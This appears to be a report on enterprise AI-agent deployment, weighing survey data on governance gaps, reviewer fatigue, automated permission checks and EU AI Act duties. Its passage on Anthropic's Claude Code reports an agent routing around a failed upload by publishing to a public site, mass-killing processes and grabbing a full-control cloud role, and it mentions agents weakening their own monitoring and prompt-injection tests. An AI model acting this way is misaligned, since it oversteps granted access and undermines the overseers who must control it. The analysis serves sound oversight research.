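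Two other surveys had similar results. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI, surveyed 260 engineers, architects and managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 64% said their organisation had deployed agents faster than teams felt fully prepared to support (Sekuj, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them*).

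The 62%, 64% and 67% figures don't confirm each other, because they measure different things. For example, a company can launch without the right safeguards because nobody knew what they were, and staff can feel unprepared for an agent even if it passed every check.

The highest figure comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a survey of 804 executives in nine countries conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. All worked at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. These were business executives, who may not know their security teams' work well. Rubrik, which supported the study, sells software that monitors agents and undoes their mistakes. Rubrik's own researchers surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders,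 and 86% expected agents to outpace their guardrails within a year (Rubrik Zero Labs, 2026), which suggests many of them thought this hadn't happened yet.

### Who has agents at all

Economist Enterprise surveyed only companies already using agents, so its 90% describes early adopters, who can be a small minority. In a 2025 survey by Cleanlab, which sells tools for making AI more reliable, only 95 of 1,837 respondents, or about 5%, had agents live in production (Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025)). Agents have since become much more common, but a survey of only those 95 respondents would not have shown how rare agents were at the time.

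Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 people in August and September 2025, all at organisations that used some kind of AI every day. Only 21% had mature governance of agents, but many had few agents to govern, as 25% used none and another 52% used them minimally. The 21% figure therefore doesn't mean that four-fifths of companies were running agents without proper control.

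That leaves 23% that used agents at least moderately, and the published figures don't show how many of those companies had mature governance. The share of all respondents using agents at that level without it could be anywhere from about 2%, if nearly all of those companies had it, to 23%, if none did. Deloitte also found that 74% expected to use agents at least moderately within two years. To match that, the share with mature governance would have to grow to about three and a half times its current level.

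Deloitte sets a fairly high standard for mature governance. It includes clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, live monitoring that flags unusual behaviour, and a record of the full chain of an agent's actions. A company with good logs but no live monitoring could reasonably answer that its governance isn't mature.

### What agents may do without approval

In the survey that Zorz describes, 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This is good evidence that autonomy is increasing, but a company would count even if it had stopped requiring approval for only one minor task. Only about three in ten respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking its work.

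An even larger survey seems to show that most corporate AI works unsupervised, though some of that AI may be simple automation. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that 54% to 59% of them, depending on the type of AI, said their systems could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. One of the types was robotic process automation, which often means software that repeats a fixed series of steps. A program that copies invoices into a spreadsheet every night would count, though it poses little of the risk that an agent does.

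Far fewer companies let AI act alone where mistakes are obviously dangerous. In a survey of security professionals by the security company Darktrace, only 14% said the teams that respond to attacks let AI take some corrective actions by itself, while 70% said a person had to approve them. Executives were more likely than other staff to believe their AI had a high level of autonomy (18%), so surveys of senior managers may overstate how much their companies delegate to AI.

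### What counts as an incident

Estimates of how many companies have had trouble with AI agents range from about half to nearly all. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published two of these estimates within a week of each other in April 2026, one in *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the security company Zenity commissioned, and the other in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026).

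| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |
| Zorz | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 75% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 21 April | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 15 April | An agent-related security incident | nearly 50% |

The wording probably explains some of the spread. If the retailer's agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, that might count as an incident, but not as a security incident. An agent that sends a customer's records to a stranger would also count as one incident, even though that is more serious.

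The 98% figure is also too high to be useful. Only about 16 of the 804 companies had avoided a disruptive incident, too few to show much about what protects a company. The specific problems Zorz lists are more informative. About a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar numbers had seen one access data it shouldn't have or start an unapproved action.

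Many companies can't count these incidents accurately. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Such a company might blame an employee for an agent's mistake, or never notice the mistake.

### What managers believe and what they can check

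Managers are more confident about their agents in general than about particular controls. In the survey Zorz describes, 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. The retailer could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second, because it can watch the agent's emails go out but has no log of the customer records the agent read to write them.

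Depending on the question, the share of companies with a visibility problem ranges from under a third to two-thirds:

- 31% told Trend Micro that they lacked observability or auditability over AI systems.
- 51% of the respondents that Zorz describes couldn't claim to audit every action.
- Two-thirds of Economist Enterprise's sample lacked full visibility into their agents.

A Rubrik executive claimed, based on the last of these findings, that two-thirds of organisations "cannot tell you what their agents did five minutes ago". That goes well beyond the evidence, because a company that logs nine of its ten agents would also count as lacking full visibility.

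Access limits show a similar mismatch. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence, which sells protection for agents. Of those leaders, 94% were confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, but only 33% enforced such limits. At least 61% were confident but didn't enforce the limits. Some of their agents may still have had suitable access, but these leaders had no dependable way of knowing.

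Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,253 professionals, found that 91% of organisations learned what an agent had done only after it had acted. This is normal for any system that people supervise through logs, and how much it matters depends on the action. In the same survey, 53% of organisations let agents write to collaboration tools, where a colleague can often correct a bad entry, while 8% let them change the systems that control who can log in, where a single mistake could give an attacker access to much of the company.

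### Do rushed launches go worse?

None of these figures shows whether haste caused the missing controls. A better test would compare rushed and unhurried companies within the same survey. Monte Carlo's survey comes fairly close. Among the builders (engineers and architects) who said they had deployed agents faster than their teams were prepared to support:

- 63% had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they weren't aware of.
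- 36% couldn't disable or reverse a failing agent within minutes.
- 70% expected to rebuild a significant part of what they had already launched.

Sekuj presents these as consequences of speed, but gives no figures for builders who hadn't rushed. If 63% of them had made the same discovery, rushing would have made no difference, whereas if 30% had, rushed builders would have been about twice as likely to make it.

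Even with those figures, the comparison would be imprecise. If 200 of the 260 respondents were builders and 150 of those had rushed, the results for those 150 and the other 50 would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

A cross-sectional survey, which questions people only once, also can't establish cause. Haste may have led teams to give agents too much access. But an engineer who has just found an agent in the wrong database is more likely to remember the launch as rushed. Or the company may have hundreds of old, badly documented systems, which would make its staff feel unprepared and its agents hard to control however long it waited to deploy them. A researcher could deal with the memory problem by asking teams at launch how much pressure they feel and checking their logs six months later, though the old systems could still skew the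 results.

Monte Carlo did publish one comparison within its sample, based on who is accountable when an agent fails:

| Who is accountable | Expect a significant rebuild | Have discovered unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering team alone | 70% | 63% |
| Engineering and leadership together | 22% | 39% |

These large differences fit the view that liability matters more than speed. A manager who will share the blame for a leak has more reason to ask whether someone restricted the agent's account. But Sekuj also associates shared accountability with slower, more deliberate deployment, so the benefit could come from the slower pace. The figures for engineering-only accountability are also identical to those for rushed builders, which may be a coincidence or may mean that the two groups were mostly the same people. To separate the effects of accountability and pace, Monte Carlo would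 need to compare rushed teams that share accountability with rushed teams that don't.

Pogorelec's account of the Vanson Bourne survey also lacks figures for slower companies. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. Still, three-quarters of these companies didn't report such a loss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that moving quickly nearly always leaves a company without oversight.

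### What breach investigations add

IBM's annual study of data breaches has an advantage over surveys of managers' worries because it covers events that have already happened. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study for IBM, which pays for it and sells security products. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five had a breach of an AI model or application, and 92% of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI.

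The 92% figure means little without knowing how many other organisations lacked the controls. IBM reports that only 40% of organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% were without them. If the two questions refer to the same controls, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| | With AI access controls | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the study | 241 | 361 |
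| Those with an AI-related breach | 10 | 111 |
| Share | 4% | 31% |

That would be a large difference, but the questions may not match, because an organisation may use some access controls without having "proper" ones. If only half of the organisations with controls had proper ones, the shares would be 8% and 23%. Hindsight is harder to adjust for, because once an attacker has broken into an AI application, almost anyone would conclude that its access controls weren't good enough. Organisations that restrict access to AI probably also do other things well.

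IBM reports that the root causes of the breaches often included familiar problems, such as compromised connections between programs, vulnerable applications and cloud misconfigurations. Incident rates were similar for open-source AI and AI from outside suppliers. Both findings suggest that how a company sets up its AI matters more than which model it chooses. IBM doesn't record whether the breached organisations had rushed.

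AI-related breaches appear to be getting more common. IBM's *13% of Organizations Reported Breaches of AI Models or Applications* (2025) covered 600 organisations. By 2026 the share had risen from 13% to more than 20%, too large a change to put down to chance. But organisations were also using more AI, so the risk for each AI system may not have risen. Every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to companies in general.

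The statistic in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) is also easy to misread. It refers to breaches in which the attackers used AI, for example to impersonate someone with a faked video, so the victim could be a company that had never adopted AI.

### Employees' own AI accounts

Shadow AI is growing too. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it was involved in 43% of the security incidents in IBM's study, more than double the share a year earlier. Shadow AI didn't necessarily cause those incidents, and investigators may have become better at looking for it.

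Verizon's annual breach report includes data on what employees do on work computers, but the company's announcement describes the results loosely. The announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that employees' use of unapproved shadow AI has tripled to 45%. The report itself, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), counts 45% of employees as regular AI users, "authorized or not", so many of them may have had permission.

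The report also found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on their work devices. If this holds for regular users, about 30% of employees (0.45 × 0.67) regularly use AI on work devices through accounts their employer doesn't control. Company source code was the data they most often submitted to outside AI services. Verizon's figures are from 2025, so the current share could be quite different.

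Some employees know the risk. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company, who said they understood the security implications, told Vanson Bourne's researchers, "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app." Training alone probably wouldn't change this manager's behaviour.

### Keys that come with the service

Data from cloud systems records actual settings, so it does not depend on what managers believe or remember. In September 2026, Datadog found that more than one in five organisations in its sample used AI services hosted by the big cloud providers. Programs can log in to these services with a long-lived key or a temporary credential.

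Microsoft's service creates and enables long-lived keys by default, and Datadog found that 97% of organisations on Microsoft's cloud left them enabled. By comparison, 17% of organisations using Amazon's main AI service used its long-lived keys, and nearly half of those using Google's Gemini used Gemini's.

The contrast between Microsoft and Amazon supports the idea that defaults matter a great deal, but it is less dramatic than the percentages suggest, because the 97% at Microsoft had keys available, whether or not anyone used them, while the 17% at Amazon were using theirs. The keys open the AI service but not necessarily anything else. A thief could run up a large bill or sell access to other people, which Datadog says criminals do. Reading the retailer's customer records would usually require another weakness, such as an agent with too much access.

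Haste doesn't explain the 97% well, since customers who take their time must be leaving the setting alone too. Microsoft could probably remove more of these keys by changing its default than its customers would by spending an extra month on each launch.

### Signs of improvement

Some controls are spreading. The World Economic Forum's annual survey found that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. This is more relevant than most survey figures because it covers checks before launch. But a company can have a process and still launch before completing it, so the result is compatible with the 62% in Zorz's article who deployed tools before the right safeguards were ready.

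Some security leaders are also holding projects back. Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, describes a December 2025 survey of 250 senior security professionals, most of whom said they were slowing agent projects. Economist Enterprise was collecting its survey responses at about the same time. Both surveys could be right if security staff were delaying the riskiest projects while other departments launched agents faster than anyone could review them. But Apono, which published the survey Mitchell describes, also has a commercial interest in how companies manage access.

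Datadog's records show slower but more certain progress on older problems. Many companies use automated systems that need cloud access to install new versions of their software. The share of organisations on Amazon's cloud that gave these systems only temporary credentials rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The share still using long-lived keys therefore fell from 55% to 46% in the last year, a relative decline of about 4% each quarter. That is faster than the rate at which companies repaired old servers, though some of the change may come from new customers joining the sample.

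The use of data perimeters, which let people or programs reach data only from trusted accounts or networks, rose from 40% to 55% in a year, but the true increase may be smaller because Datadog also began counting some newer kinds of perimeter. Over the same period, the share of organisations running servers in their main administrative account rose from 9% to 14%. An attacker who takes over one of those servers may be able to take over the organisation's whole cloud.

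Written policies have not kept up with AI adoption, and in three quite different samples only about a third of organisations had one. Trend Micro found that 38% had a comprehensive AI policy. BriefGlance's *Darktrace Finds 76% of Security Pros Worry About AI Agent Risks* reports that 37% had a formal policy on deploying AI securely, down eight points from the year before. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that 68% in IBM's study had no AI governance policy in place, and about half of those were still writing one. That was up from 63% in 2025, but the rise could be due to chance.

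Some companies probably still have their old AI policies but no longer think they cover what their AI now does. Deloitte quotes the head of AI strategy at a European bank, who said that companies had prepared for AI, "but for a different future". For example, the retailer's engineer couldn't use a rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot to decide which records the email agent may read.

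## Can human oversight keep pace with autonomous agents?

A company has to enforce a safer server setting only once, but someone has to approve each risky action an agent takes. If the agent does twice as much work, people have about twice as many actions to approve. A company can therefore start with good oversight of an agent and gradually lose that oversight as the agent does more work, even if nobody removes a control. This makes agents harder to oversee than earlier technologies, at least where oversight depends on people's attention.

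### What oversight consists of

Oversight of agents has six main parts, and each tends to fail in its own way as the agents multiply.

| Part | What it involves | How it fails under load |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of every agent and its owner | Teams add agents, and agents start helpers of their own, faster than anyone updates the list |
| Permissions | Limits on what each agent can read or change | Staff widen access to save time and never narrow it again |
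| Approval | A person's consent before certain actions | Requests pile up, so people click through them |
| Logs | A record of what each agent did | Useful entries disappear among millions of routine ones |
| Review | Checks of the log afterwards | Staff read a shrinking share of it |
| Power to stop | A way to halt an agent and undo its work | The agent finishes before anyone notices a problem |

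Better design can prevent some of these failures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry of agents that companies regularly compare with the agents that are running. Systems should deny access to any agent that isn't in the registry. A team in a hurry then can't put off registration until after the launch, because an unregistered agent won't work.

Organisations often expand agents' permissions for convenience. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The organisation's logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

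Staff who review logs can also take a long time to find a rare mistake. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and one in 10,000 sends a customer's records to the wrong person. That makes ten leaks a day. If staff check a random 1% of actions, they will find one leak every ten days on average, and about 100 will happen in that time. An automatic search for customer records leaving the company would work much better, but automatic searches only find the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to look for.

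### How many reviewers do 200 agents need?

Approval can prevent a leak, but it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose those 100,000 actions come from 200 agents that each take 500 a day, and the company requires a person's approval for 5% of them. At two minutes each, the 5,000 daily decisions take 167 hours, the work of about 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts without breaks.

If the company has only four reviewers when the launch date arrives, it can postpone the launch. Otherwise it has to lower the share of actions that need approval, the time for each decision, or both:

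| Share of actions needing approval | Time per decision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 minutes | 21 |
| 5% | 23 seconds | 4 |
| 1% | 2 minutes | 4 |
| 1% | 23 seconds | 1 |

Austin's model of hidden shortcuts suggests that the time spent on each decision will shrink first. Managers can see the launch date and the length of the queue, but they can't easily see whether a reviewer read a request properly. By contrast, the share of actions that need approval is a setting, so someone has to decide to lower it.

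Lowering the share is sometimes reasonable. If most of the 5,000 requests are trivial, reviewers may catch more problems when they see only the 1,000 most dangerous ones. But a company with a deadline may choose 1% to suit the number of reviewers it has rather than the risks it faces.

The workload could also grow quickly as agents take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year, and that those of public models had reached up to 27 hours.

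This trend may not hold for other kinds of work. Reid and colleagues describe software as something of an exception, because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. A time horizon also measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs or how many approvals it needs, but a reviewer still can't properly check a day's worth of skilled work in two minutes.

### How people answer an agent's requests

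Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each command by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 3% were bad. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

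The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request would reach the fiftieth in less than two hours. Part of the decline may be because testers who approve everything get through requests faster, so more of them reach that point.

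The experiment probably doesn't give a reliable figure for real companies. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so an engineer might be more careful with a company's customer database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer without interruption. But even if real engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

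Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers blocked six commands that the check allowed, so a person and the check together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Many users avoid permission requests altogether. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Even without a deadline, these users may have wanted to avoid the annoyance of dozens of interruptions a day.

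Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more often. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises research that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9% over a similar range of experience.

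These users seem to be supervising the agent instead of approving its actions. That may make sense for someone who watches the agent work and can undo its mistakes. It would work poorly for the retailer's email agent, because a clerk who interrupts it after it has sent a message is too late to stop the message. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the research, adds that some users may simply be changing a default they never wanted. The median stretch of work was also short, at about 45 seconds, although the longest stretches nearly doubled in three months to more than 45 minutes.

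### Do reviewers grow careless or learn to trust?

When people approve more requests over time, they may be getting careless, or the agents may be getting better. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. The study covered 11,429 reviews and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

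Reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the earlier part and 36.8% in the later part. The share approved rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the average number of comments per review fell by 22%. The reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, since approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

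Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust does, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. But reviewers usually have less to say when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections, so better code would also produce fewer comments. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code.

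The change in behaviour was also fairly small. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up that looked for signs of habit in the reviewers' comments, suggests the change may be too small to show up in simple statistics about their words. About 28% of the reviewers in the original study became less approving.

Older research gives more reason to worry. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to warn people of a problem, they missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without the aid. Psychologists call this overreliance on machines "automation bias." The article also describes experiments from around 1950 in which people watching for rare signals became much worse at spotting them within half an hour.

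A company could test its reviewers by occasionally adding a fake dangerous request to the queue. If reviewers stop catching the fakes, better agents aren't the only reason approval rates are rising. The test would take little effort once set up, and it would make careless approval visible to managers, as Austin's model requires.

### What a company loses by asking less often

In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used purchasing records from a multinational company to measure the trade-off between human effort and errors. The records cover 251,734 cases, each a series of steps such as creating an order, receiving the goods and paying the invoice. They had a simulated agent learn from the first 80% of cases which step usually came next, then tested it on the remaining 20%.

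At each step the agent either chose the most common next step or passed the decision to a person. It passed on decisions in situations with fewer than 50 earlier examples, and in those that usually involved large sums. It also did so when the records gave no clear answer. Pal and Bhattacharya measured this uncertainty as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of past cases in which each possible next step followed. Two equally common next steps give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. A company that sets a higher limit lets the agent decide alone in less predictable situations.

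| Entropy limit | Decisions passed to a person, per case | Cases with no agent error | Cases with no agent error and no human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Moving from the strictest limit in the table to the loosest saves 112 human decisions per 100 cases but adds about ten failed cases. That is about 11 decisions saved for each additional failed case, or 22 minutes of a reviewer's time at two minutes per decision. The company benefits from asking less often only if the average failed case takes less time than that to fix.

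Managers can also overestimate how much an agent can do alone if they look only at individual steps. In the full set of records, with a limit of 2 bits, the agent could have taken 72.2% of steps without asking. But only 49.6% of cases consisted entirely of such steps, because a case needs a person if even one step is difficult.

The table probably overstates how often a modern agent would make errors. The simulated agent looked up past frequencies and had no language model to help it understand an invoice. The simulation also counted any departure from what the company had done as an error, even if the agent's choice would have been fine.

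The calculation is also too generous because it assumes that people always decide correctly. If they approve most mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, passing decisions to them achieves much less. That would weaken the strictest setting most, because it relies most on people. To know how much approval helps, a company therefore needs to measure the accuracy of its reviewers as well as its agents.

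### Who is responsible in a team of agents

When a company divides a job among several agents, each agent may leave the safety of the whole job to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested this with a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

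Researchers assigned the job of writing programs to detect sepsis either to a single AI agent or to a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

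These gaps are hard to predict. When the task was to build a news recommender that doesn't spread misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a team is safe because its members are safe individually, or because the team did well on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job, so they were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients or fix the problem. Across all models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for these behaviours.

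That explanation may be somewhat overstated. The researchers used another AI model to classify the agents' behaviour, and it had access to each attempt's outcome, which could have biased it toward finding neglect in attempts that went badly. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The researchers also tried several remedies. The table shows how much each improved on an ordinary team in the sepsis task:

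| Change to the team | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (uncertain) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Naming a safety lead worked unevenly across models, and doing so alongside a written specification was the most reliable approach. This also has drawbacks, since a program that catches more sepsis cases usually treats more patients and costs more to run. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

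Asking the agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions included looking for safety problems. This should worry companies that plan to replace human approval with approval by other agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for actions with moderate stakes. Naming a safety lead, by contrast, takes only a few lines of instructions, so even a rushed team could do it before launch.

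### What nearly went wrong at Anthropic

Anthropic describes three cases in which its own staff were using Claude Code and the automated check blocked a dangerous action:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It also lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.
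- An employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent reached for a role with full control of the cloud account.

The first case resembles what the Australian Signals Directorate calls specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. Permission limits seem to have been the weak control in all three cases, although some of the commands might not have worked. For example, an agent that can't reach public websites can't publish anything on them, however it interprets its instructions.

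Anthropic doesn't mention a deadline in any of these cases, so blaming haste would be a guess. The agents may have had broad access because it made them more useful, and a company can make that choice without time pressure.

Pal and Bhattacharya also cite a better-known failure, in which Air Canada's customer-service chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares and the airline was held liable for negligent misrepresentation. Here too, it is unclear whether haste played a part. It seems that nothing checked the chatbot's answers against the airline's own rules. The case shows that a company can be liable for what its AI tells customers, which gives it a reason to add such a check.

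### Where agents are easier to control than staff

Optimists about oversight point out that a company can control its agents more uniformly than its employees. It can apply a new limit to every agent at once, record every action that passes through its software, and revoke an agent's credentials in seconds. Garner Health, for instance, used a central setting to make Anthropic's automated check the default for all 550 employees. Training 550 people to read approval requests carefully would take much longer and might not work.

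An automated check can also examine all 100,000 daily actions in the earlier example, not just 5% of them. If ten are dangerous and the check blocks 89% of dangerous actions, it stops about nine. False alarms are a harder problem, because a check that also blocks 1% of safe actions produces about 1,000 of them a day. If the company sent every blocked action to a person, its reviewers would have to find the nine dangerous actions among more than 1,000 requests.

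When an action is blocked, Claude Code saves reviewers' time by looking for a safer way to do the job or asking the user. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A company still has to make sure that the alternative is safer.

Evidence from real use also favours the automated check. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose between the two, and if they chose manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would look worse even if approval helped.

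Another of Anthropic's results is weaker evidence for the check than it seems, because the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. An outside company made 720 attempts to trick Claude models with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent read, and none succeeded with the check on. Without the check, the success rate against the latest models was only 0.09%, which would mean less than one success in 720. In a harder test with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, the check still missed 7% of attacks after Anthropic had improved it.

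Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. Together with the safety results, this suggests that speed and security can rise together, although the busiest teams may have been the first to adopt the check. The check is now on by default for many customers, so hurried teams get it without extra work. However, this default also gives agents more autonomy, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

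The drawback of uniform control is that one bad setting can affect every agent at once. If the 200 agents work around the clock, together they take about 70 actions a minute, so a fault that takes ten minutes to notice could affect about 700 actions. Two hundred clerks would make plenty of mistakes, but they would rarely all make the same one at once. Agents can also weaken their own monitoring, so a company should keep the logs where its agents can't change them.

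### What official guidance and EU law require

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published guidance that is more cautious than Anthropic's. They told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad access. By that standard, the retailer probably shouldn't connect its email agent to the full customer database at all.

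The agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy, expanding both as the organisation learns how the agent behaves, and reducing them again if something fails. Starting small also makes the review workload more manageable. A company that begins with 20 agents instead of 200 needs about two reviewers, and it can learn which requests need their attention before it adds more agents.

People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest requiring it where mistakes would do serious harm, for example before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. This fits the evidence on attention, since reviewers are more likely to read ten serious requests than 500 trivial ones. But the agencies also want organisations to monitor agents' internal processes as well as their inputs and outputs, so a person or program has to read the resulting logs,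 which the agencies warn can be enormous and repetitive.

All of this is guidance, which a company with a deadline can ignore. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that use AI systems will have a legal duty to oversee them and keep logs, but only if the law classes the systems as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use high-risk systems must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system operates
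- assign competent people to oversee it
- keep logs for at least six months
- report risks and incidents to the supplier and the authorities
- tell workers if they use the system in the workplace.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU adopted amendments in July 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that they postponed the rules for one main group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. This group includes many systems for recruitment and credit scoring. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Companies now have more time to prepare, but TSB's experience suggests that extra time helps only if they use it for the missing checks.

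An agent that answers a retailer's emails probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so these duties may never require the retailer to keep a log. Even where they apply, a company could comply on paper and still have weak oversight. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, he argued that such oversight can mainly serve to shift blame onto whoever clicked "approve". A competent reviewer with 23 seconds per request would be in that position. If the company's logs recorded how long each decision took, an inspector could at least see that the reviewer had no time to read the requests.

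## How much security might haste cost? A worked estimate

Nobody seems to have measured how much less secure a company becomes when it rushes an AI agent into use. The closest studies are on related questions, such as how deadlines affect software quality and how mergers affect hospital data. They help to show which numbers an estimate needs and how much it depends on each of them, though they don't provide a single figure.

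### What the main studies measured

The table lists the main effects. *Dark Clouds on the Horizon?* (Li, Kettinger and Yoo, 2024) is the source for the cloud-storage result. It found an early rise in hospital breaches that later faded.

| Source | Outcome | Size | Period | What the researchers compared | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuutila and colleagues | Software quality | Lower in most high-quality studies | Review published in 2019 | Work under more and less time pressure | Haste |
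| He and colleagues | Automated code warnings | 1.30 times as many | 2024–2025 | Projects that adopted Cursor and similar ones that didn't | Adoption of a faster tool |
| Kim and Kwon | All breaches of patient data | 3.08 times the risk | Published in 2019 | Hospitals with and without electronic records | Adoption |
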